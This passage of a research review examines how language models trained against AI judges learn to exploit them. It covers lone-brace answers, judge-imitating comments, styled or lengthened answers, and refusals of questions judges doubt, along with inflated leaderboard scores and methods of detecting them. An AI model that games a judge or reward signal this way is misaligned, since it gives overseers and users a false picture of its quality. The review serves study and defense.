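Exposure predicts only which pattern becomes common first. Once most answers use that pattern, another can replace it only if the judge accepts the new one more often. In all six runs where a second pattern later became common, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. The judge's error rate therefore matters more as training continues.

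### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The training again used group relative policy optimisation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a question, each accepted answer gets the advantage

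$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where the 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.8. They accepted about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives 0.7. An accepted bad answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on training when the problem was hard.

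Bad answers also face stronger competition on easy problems. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than average when the average acceptance rate is 21%, but slightly worse when it is 64%, so training would discourage it in the second case. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

The patterns appeared naturally about 70 times too rarely for exploitation to start within the 300 steps of each run. A chatbot is unlikely to produce a lone brace unless its training data contain some, but chatbots already produce bold text and bulleted lists all the time.

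### Does a more accurate judge help?

A judge can become more accurate on ordinary answers and still be exploitable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small judge to check mathematical answers. On cases that a rule-based checker had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%. But a model trained with the fine-tuned judge learned to fool it, and its best average score on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for a model trained with the original judge.

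Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges and found a likely reason. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. A standard accuracy test would miss this flaw because ordinary answers hardly ever consist of a lone brace. Similarly, in the Meta and Yale experiment in the previous section, two judges with almost equal accuracy led to opposite outcomes.

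Accuracy seems to offer more protection among judges without special fine-tuning. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. (This is not the Wang who led the planted-bias experiments.) The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer.

Before training, Wang measured how well each judge separated right from wrong solutions. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the judge gives a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang then measured how deeply training fooled the judge, as a share of the largest possible rise in its false-positive rate:

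$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{after}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{before}}}{1-\text{FPR}_{\text{before}}}$$

These are the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of the test problems before training:

| Judge | AUC | Wrong solutions accepted before (%) | Wrong solutions accepted after (%) | Depth | Model's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16 | 47 | 0.37 | 33 |
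| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27 | 86 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28 | 76 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27 | 89 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45 | 91 | 0.83 | 11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43 | 99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45 | 99 | 0.98 | 9 |

Training tended to fool the more accurate judges less deeply. Over all 12 combinations of model and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was -0.69 (95% interval -0.94 to -0.14). The true uncertainty is larger because the combinations share models and judges. Accuracy also leaves much of the variation in depth unexplained, since the three judges with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.84 ended with depths from 0.67 to 0.85.

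The solutions that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. In almost every combination, the wrong solutions that passed were shorter on average than those that failed, so padding wasn't the cause.

Another possible explanation is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the model's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, and the model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the model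 began exploiting it sooner. But this change reduced both the judge's accuracy and its ability relative to the model, so the result fits either explanation.

Wang chose pairs of judge-model combinations in advance to test whether the judge's own accuracy or its lead over the model better explains how soon training fools it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner, which favors accuracy as the explanation. But the study used only two models, so accuracy and lead were too closely related for its 12 combinations to separate their effects. The one judge smaller than its model gave no clear evidence either way, so the role of the capability gap is unresolved.

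The judging procedure can also matter. Kenton and colleagues found that exploitation came faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded one. Similarly, tone swayed pairwise verdicts more than ratings in Tripathi and colleagues' tests. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic trained to argue that each solution was wrong, exploitation fell and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic exploited the judge too, winning almost every case by writing at length until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words.

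### When several judges share an error

If different judges made unrelated errors, requiring several of them to agree would remove most of the opportunity to exploit them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answered grade-school problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers that passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

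That gap has a ceiling. Let *E* be the model's accuracy, *T* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is *ET* + (1 - *E*)*F*, so

$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate} - E = (1-E)F - E(1-T) \le 1-E$$

In one of Zhou's runs, the judge accepted 91% of the trained model's wrong answers and 97% of its correct ones. The model's accuracy was 0.20, so the gap between the judge's pass rate and the accuracy was 0.80 × 0.91 - 0.20 × 0.03, or about 0.72. The gap could not have exceeded 0.80, because a judge can pass at most all the answers, but the experiment showed that training came close to that limit. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 0.84, which limited the gap to 0.16, and the observed gap was 0.09.

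Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. The figures below are from the run with the mildest results:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44 | 55 |

Training accounts for only part of this overlap. Llama accepted almost half the wrong answers before training, and training added 9 points. In Wang's experiment, the errors that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge. How well errors transfer evidently depends on the pair of judges.

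Using the three-judge panel as the reward did not help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share of wrong answers accepted by a held-out judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou offers a mathematical explanation. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then making wrong answers more plausible can't lower their chance of passing under any sensible voting rule. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related problem with correct answers. Judges shared a doubt about certain correct answers, and the trained model learned to refuse those questions. Using a jury of judges did not remove the problem.

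Zhou had more success when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the model's only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer before scoring. Zhou calls this de-anchoring, because the judge's solution no longer depends on the one it has been shown. An independent judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. In a version that Zhou used as the training reward, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

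The two prompts differ in the order of work, but one also replaces the judge's opinion with a matching rule, which could account for part of the improvement.

De-anchoring, in which a judge commits to its own solution first, also requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 computer programs, with no training involved. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the programs' real success rate was 0.59 for the chosen programs, compared with 0.20 for a single program. The chosen programs worked hardly more often. De-anchoring increased this judge's gap to 0.64 but reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23. The method needs an answer that can be matched, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't have.

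### From wrong answers to human preference

Lyu and colleagues, Wang and Zhou worked mainly on mathematics problems with known answers and mostly with small models. Applying their results to human preference is an inference, because readers may differ on whether they like a longer answer, while a wrong sum is wrong for all of them.

Studies of open-ended tasks address the question more directly, but they usually use other judges in place of people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of three models with human graders in medicine and science, and the panel agreed with the graders about as well as human graders typically agree with each other. But the graders judged whether an answer met stated criteria, and a reader may prefer an answer that meets fewer of them.

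For preferences, the natural counterpart of a false positive is a comparison in which the judge prefers the rewritten answer and people don't. Suppose a model adds an unrequested table to 40% of its answers, and only the judge prefers the result in 15% of those cases. Suppose it also adds a joke to 2% of its answers, and only the judge prefers the result in 60% of those. For every 256 answers, the model would receive about 15 undeserved rewards for tables and about 3 for jokes. If exposure works the same way here, training would exploit tables first, even though the judge and people disagree four times as often about jokes.

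A model's starting win rate limits how much its score can be inflated. A model that already wins 90% of its comparisons can gain at most 10 more percentage points from the judge, while one that wins 30% can gain up to 70. Unless people come to like the answers less, the part of this gain not matched by human preferences can't exceed those limits, so a weak model facing a strong baseline has the most room for inflation.

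## Do published rankings show inflated scores?

A few published rankings do show inflated scores. In 2024, some models trained on preference data placed much higher on judge-scored leaderboards than in human votes. It is hard to tell how much of each gap is inflation. A leaderboard usually gives one score per model, without human votes on the same answers or a score from before the tuning, so readers have to infer that tuning raised the judge's score without a matching gain in human votes. They also rarely know what the developer intended. Rankings can also differ for reasons other than inflation, such as a different mix of questions.

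### Judge scores and tests with answer keys

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judge scores with correctness. They combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style), which has 152,380 questions with known answers.

The researchers took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, and scored each one before and after training it with direct preference optimisation on the same preference pairs. The Arena-Hard score comes from a language-model judge, and the other three scores come from SOS-Bench.

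| Example answers | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. All three falls in knowledge and Magpie's 5-point gain in safety exceed the margin of error, but none of the changes in instruction following do. A large rise in judge score therefore came with no general rise in correctness. People might still have preferred the new answers, because a model can learn to explain things better without knowing more, but nobody asked people which answers they preferred.

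Feuer and colleagues also compared how existing leaderboards scored eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers, but at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, so human votes also seem to depend only partly on what the tests measure. With only eight models, the 95% interval around the 0.40 runs from about -0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to show whether Arena-Hard's judge follows the tests less closely than people do.

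To find out what drives the judge's verdicts, the researchers changed Arena-Hard's instructions. Besides an overall preference, the judge now had to say which answer was better on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models' overall scores correlated with their scores on the criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
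|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style and completeness first, but the 0.999 correlation between style and the overall verdict is suspiciously high. A judge that gives all its preferences together may be repeating its overall verdict under "style", the vaguest of the five headings. If so, the correlation is not evidence of what causes the verdict. The correlation for correctness is also high.

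Their other experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. The researchers altered every answer from their highest-scoring model in one of four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. The model's score fell by 8% when the wording was repetitive and bland, 13% when each answer got one important fact wrong, 63% when the answers were compressed as far as possible, and 96% when the tone was obnoxious and sarcastic.

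The judge thus penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as a factual error. But GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak judge, and it may have missed many of the errors rather than detected them and given them little weight. Human voters might have missed them too, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did when the answers sounded assertive.

### Preference-tuned models on AlpacaEval and in human votes

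The clearest discrepancy involves a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a variant of direct preference optimisation that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so training is less likely to favor long answers. They had Gemma write up to five answers to each training question, used a reward model to decide which were better, and trained Gemma on those preferences. They then submitted the trained model to Chatbot Arena to see whether users agreed with the automatic scores.

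NVIDIA's model card *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct* (2024) also reports both kinds of result, for a larger model trained with a reward model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures below are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Place on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 51.1 | 36th (September 2024) |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with SimPO | 72.4 | 25th (September 2024) |
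| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 57.6 | 9th, or 26th with style control (October 2024) |

The tuned Gemma came first among the eight leading AlpacaEval models that Meng and colleagues list, 17 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, but ranked 25th in human votes on Chatbot Arena. Nemotron was first on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the verified part of AlpacaEval's leaderboard on 1 October 2024, and ninth on Chatbot Arena three weeks later. Gemma scored about 15 points higher than Nemotron on AlpacaEval, even though voters ranked it 16 places lower.

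Length doesn't explain Gemma's score, because its answers were about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and AlpacaEval had already controlled for length. Voters moved the model up 11 places, so some of the rise was deserved. But a change in rank can't be subtracted from a change in win rate, so these figures alone don't show how much of the gain in win rate was unmatched by voters' preferences.

A rough estimate is possible with data from Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*. They used reward models to score answers to AlpacaEval's questions and compared the resulting win rates with those implied by Chatbot Arena ratings. If the evaluator's win rate for a model is *J* and the human one is *H*, their mismatch degree is

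$$\text{MD} = \frac{|J-H|}{\max(H,\,1-H)}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the baseline and the Skywork reward model as the evaluator, the mismatch degree was 0.155 for the original Gemma and 0.639 for the SimPO version. Because the denominator of the mismatch degree lies between 0.5 and 1, the evaluator overrated the tuned model by at least 32 percentage points (0.639 × 0.5) and the original by at most 15.5. The tuned model's gain over the original was therefore at least 16 points larger with the evaluator than with voters, or about 24 points larger if voters were evenly split between each Gemma and GPT-4o-mini.

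This gain was measured with a reward model, not a prompted judge, and the human win rates come from votes on other questions. But Skywork was not the reward model used in Gemma's training, so the training added something that raised scores from more than one evaluator. Scores from four other reward models also mismatched the human votes on the tuned Gemma, by 0.162 to 0.554.

Zhu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern among the 228 models with answers on AlpacaEval. Their reward models gave high scores to a class of preference-tuned models, mostly of around 7 billion parameters. Many of these never entered Chatbot Arena, so they have no human rankings for comparison. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked WizardLM-13B, another small model, above GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the paper's own human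 evaluation ranked it below. The paper suggests that the model's fine-tuning on a wide range of instructions suited AlpacaEval's questions, which would be specialization rather than inflation.

Preference tuning can raise a judge's score with or without harming correctness. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Llama 3 8B, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. With half the learning rate, the win rate still reached 44.6%, and the other two scores hardly changed. The tuned Gemma also kept its mathematics and knowledge scores. The gain did not appear on every judge-scored benchmark. The Llama version with the 53.7% win rate went from 8.1 to 8.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge.

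### Ten models trained by AI agents

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found much closer agreement between judges and people. (This Huang did not lead the study of fine-tuned mathematics judges.) Ten AI models worked as research agents, each with six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. The agents chose their own data and training methods. The researchers then ran the ten chatbots on 20 benchmarks and had visitors compare their answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The ratings are based on 795 votes.

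The two benchmarks that best matched the human ratings both use a judge to score chat answers. Their rank correlations with the ratings were 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard v2.0. Next were SciCode, a coding test (0.82), and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (0.77). Two mathematics competitions showed no clear relationship with the ratings (0.10 and -0.30). The model that scored best on one of them ranked eighth with voters, partly because its long hidden reasoning often left only a short or forced answer.

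For judges, these are good results. The rank correlation that Huang and colleagues use is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With ten models, a correlation of 0.95 means that the squared differences add up to 8. A model three places out of position would contribute 9 by itself, so WildBench placed no model more than two positions away from its human rank. Arena-Hard's 0.85 allows an error of up to four places.

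Six of the ten agents finished with preference optimisation on public data, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used SimPO, the method used to train the overrated Gemma. Preference tuning evidently doesn't always produce a large discrepancy. However, Gemini's run used only 19 hours of GPU time, and the agents had no particular judge to target. Their instructions named no benchmark and said that the results would be evaluated by people and on unseen tests.

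With only ten models, the correlations are still very uncertain. Huang and colleagues note that a correlation between about -0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.79 to 0.99 for WildBench and 0.46 to 0.97 for Arena-Hard, so the data don't establish that either is better than SciCode. WildBench's correlation was also the highest of many noisy estimates, so chance probably raised it somewhat. It was 0.79 when the agents trained their models further and new voters compared them.

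A high correlation also does not show that the judge and the voters agreed for good reasons. The median length of a model's answers correlated with its human rating at 0.78, not far below Arena-Hard's figure. Voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the decisive comparisons where lengths differed. These correlations use ratings without style control, so a shared preference for long answers could account for part of the agreement.

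### How a judge can rank most models well and still overrate a few

Ordinary models differ mainly in general ability. A stronger model tends to be more accurate, clearer and more complete, so a judge that gives these properties the wrong weights will still put the models in roughly the right order. The ten agent-built models were also easy to tell apart. Without style control, their ratings spanned 365 points, so voters would prefer the best to the worst about 89% of the time.

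Tuning to a judge breaks this link by raising only the properties the judge overvalues. Even so, the correlation with human votes can stay high after a tuned model joins the ranking. Suppose a judge and human voters rank 100 models identically, except that the judge puts the voters' 25th choice first. That model is 24 places out, and the 24 models it overtakes are each one place out:

$$\sum d_i^2 = 24^2 + 24 = 600, \qquad \rho = 1-\frac{6\times 600}{100\times 9{,}999} \approx 0.996$$

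The leaderboard would correlate almost perfectly with human votes and still rank the wrong model first. The irrelevant fixed reply that beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval would have lowered the benchmark's correlation just as little.

One badly overrated model is more visible in a ranking of ten. If the judge put the voters' eighth choice first and kept the rest in order, the correlation would fall to 0.66. That is still just above the threshold Huang and colleagues use to distinguish a correlation from chance, so a reader who saw only the coefficient might conclude that the judge tracks human preference.

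Many published comparisons are this small. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compares benchmarks with Chatbot Arena on nine models. It reports correlations of 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.83 for MT-Bench, 0.86 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for its own method, in which models debate each other and a committee of models decides the winner. With so few models, the differences among these figures mean very little.

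### Tuning to human voters

Comparing a judge with human votes assumes that the votes are a sound standard. Developers can also tune models to win votes, and the agents in *RSI Arena* quickly learned to do so. In the second stage, each agent received three more days for training and the records of its model's 213 to 276 comparisons. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system message and training answers to encourage longer replies.

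The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the model's rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's own chatbot to 35 points below. Some of this was surely real improvement, since a 61-token answer is often too short to be useful. The agents also responded to complaints about substance, such as incomplete answers and needless refusals. But across the ten models, gains in human ratings were not clearly related to gains on the benchmarks (a correlation of -0.19).

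Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of tuning a model to voters' preferences. In April 2025 the version on Chatbot Arena turned out to differ from the one Meta had released publicly. The platform's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), called the Arena version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The platform attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of the platform's policy. It published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

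Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example of the model's style. When asked for the time, the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering. Surge AI also rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This doesn't show that the voters were wrong, because people often disagree about chatbot answers, as Soumik's two raters did.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, reported that selective testing had distorted Chatbot Arena more widely. A few large companies had tested many private versions of their models and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The highest of several noisy scores reflects luck as well as quality. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth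 of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. It discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The platform says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It still promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

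LMArena's calculation accounts for luck but not for developers deliberately selecting versions that voters like. Fresh votes wouldn't correct for that selection, because they would favor the same versions. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since the site is meant to help developers find the version people prefer. Whether it is one depends on whether voters prefer better answers or, as in Surge AI's example, more decorated ones.

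*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena's own rankings, because a language model, not human voters, judged the answers. The objection is fair, but the Chatbot Arena data still doubled the model's score on a benchmark scored by a language model. Arena-Hard's questions come from the same site, so the model may have become better at answering them, or better at writing what the judge favors. Without human votes on the answers, the two explanations can't be separated.

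Tuning to voters also makes inflated judge scores harder to identify, because a model tuned only to voters could make an accurate judge look biased against it.

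## How can an inflated score be detected?

Only human votes on the same answers can measure how much a judge's score rose without a matching rise in human preference, and collecting them costs far more than running a judge again. Cheaper tests can show where a rise comes from, or that it is suspicious enough to justify collecting the votes. Length and style control are the cheapest because they reuse existing verdicts, but they account only for the properties included in the regression. The tests described here need new rewrites, verdicts or labels, and are listed roughly in order of cost.

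### Rewriting the answers

If a model's gain comes from style, it should shrink when that style is removed. An auditor can have another model rewrite the model's new answers in the length and layout of its old ones, without changing any facts, and have the judge score them again. Any gain that remains probably came from the content. The opposite test keeps the style and changes the content, for instance by adding an error to each answer. If the scores don't fall, the judge isn't rewarding accuracy.

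*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines both tests in a benchmark for reward models. Each of its 1,327 questions on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code has a right answer and a wrong one, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Of the nine possible pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, three match in style, three have the fuller style on the right answer, and three have it on the wrong answer. An evaluator that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three groups.

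| Evaluator | Right answer is fuller (%) | Same style (%) | Wrong answer is fuller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest overall accuracy of nearly 40 evaluators, yet it did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer had the fuller style. SOLAR had the opposite bias, towards short answers. These are 2024 models, so the test's design is now more useful than their scores. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a vague clause to the false version raised it to 4.66.

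The short answers are summaries, so they lose content as well as style. For general knowledge, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351. A reader might sometimes prefer a long answer with one error to a short correct one. An auditor can reduce this problem by changing only the layout. The model that does the rewriting should also paraphrase the old answers, so that both versions get whatever polish it adds. Tripathi and colleagues' test of assertive rewrites lacked that control.

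RM-Bench checks evaluators' choices against correctness, so it can't test their judgment on matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench for this purpose, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, from poems to product reviews. The benchmark excludes texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and includes only pairs in which at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen judges agreed with the annotators only 53.9% of the time on average.

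The paper calls this average no better than chance, but the scores behind it vary widely. The standard error on the 1,200 English pairs is 1.4 points, so ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 68.7%, is far above chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below chance. It must consistently favor something that the annotators disliked, and a writer could exploit that preference. Scores for single genres are much less precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on scripts, but those percentages imply only about two dozen pairs of each.

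The pairs also match less closely on length than the paper suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts cause much of the difference (the medians are 962 and 792). A judge that favored length would probably have scored higher because of this difference, so length bias probably doesn't explain the low scores. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reuses 263 of the pairs to test more recent judges. An auditor can also use the pairs to test the judge in question. If it barely agrees with people on such pairs, a higher score from it for creative writing is weak evidence that the writing is better.

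### Asking a different judge

A held-out judge can detect inflation, such as preference leakage, that depends on the tuning judge's particular preferences. The auditor has both judges score the same answers and compares how much the win rate rises under each. If it rises by 15 points under one judge and 5 under the other, at least one of those figures must misstate the size of the improvement.

Agreement between the judges proves much less, because different judges can make the same mistakes. Answers that gpt-oss-120b wrongly rated highly also scored well with GPT-4.1. After a model was trained on mathematics problems, three judges from different families all accepted 55% of its wrong answers. In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, even scores from GPT-4o-mini, the strictest held-out judge, would have revealed only about half of the unmatched gain.

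*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* measured how misleading agreement among judges can be. Three people and five judges from different companies scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation between two judges' scores was 0.356 on average, and between two people's scores it was 0.357, so the judges seemed as consistent as the people. But the correlation between a judge's scores and a person's was only 0.207. On task quality, which has requirements a reader can check, the correlation was 0.418 between a judge and a person and 0.474 between two people.

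Judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent. On a second set of answers, about health, the most similar pair among 14 judges was GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model, with a similarity of 0.72. Two Qwen3 models had a similarity of 0.50, and the average pair had 0.16.

The paper recommends a comparison that is fair to both judges and people. The auditor sets one human rater aside, averages the other raters' scores, and checks whether the judge matches that average as well as the rater who was set aside. Without this step, judges look better than they are, because an average of several people is less noisy than one person and therefore easier to match. The researchers report the results as angles, which correspond roughly to these correlations:

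| What the raters scored | One judge | Average of five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Averaging five judges beats a single person on task quality but not on the other two measures. The researchers extrapolate that no number of such judges would match a person on those. For hallucinations this conclusion is fragile, since the projected limit is about 0.43 and the person scored 0.44. The answers were also ordinary, and answers tuned to a judge could widen the gap between judges and people.

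### Comparing traits before and after

A rise in score is easier to interpret if the auditor knows how the answers changed. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) released *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit that can compare two versions of a model. For each question, a language model picks the answer with more of a given trait, such as confidence, emojis or flattery. The standard list has 40 traits.

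Each trait's strength is the number of pairs where the new answer has more of the trait, minus the number where it has less, divided by the total number of pairs. This equals the factor score in PROFILE. A strength of 0 means the trait hasn't changed overall.

The researchers used the toolkit to compare the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena with the one that Meta released. The Arena version's strength was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. A strength of 0.97 for verbosity means that it wrote the more verbose answer to at least 97% of the prompts. The toolkit can also measure which traits voters reward. In a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes, voters most strongly rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11).

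A trait that has grown isn't evidence of inflation by itself, because people may want more of it. The auditor also needs to know whether the judge rewards the trait more than people do. In another dataset, each of about 10,000 pairs had votes from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, with different people covering different pairs. The strengths show which traits each group favored:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
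|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored the same traits as people, but somewhat more strongly. Part of the difference may be noise, since careless or inconsistent votes make people's preferences look weaker. The judge and the non-experts hardly differed on verbosity, so whether a longer answer's score counts as inflated can depend on which human raters are used for comparison. The most suspicious traits are those that have increased a lot and that the judge rewards more than the relevant people do. An exposure audit also measures how often the judge wrongly accepts each pattern.

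*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that could reveal traits nobody thought to put on a fixed list. It extracts a short list of principles, called a constitution, from a set of choices. A language model looks at each pair of answers and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the politer answer. The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how many choices each rule predicts, and selects the best. Another model then tries to reproduce the original choices using only the selected rules. An auditor could run this on the judge's choices and on people's choices between the same answers, then compare the two constitutions.

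To test whether the method can find preferences that differ from a model's own, the researchers reversed the human votes in AlpacaEval's data. GPT-4o's choices normally matched only 27% of the reversed votes. With rules extracted from 65 pairs, its choices matched 66% of the reversed votes on new pairs. The method can therefore recover an unusual preference from little data, although the rules didn't account for about a third of the votes.

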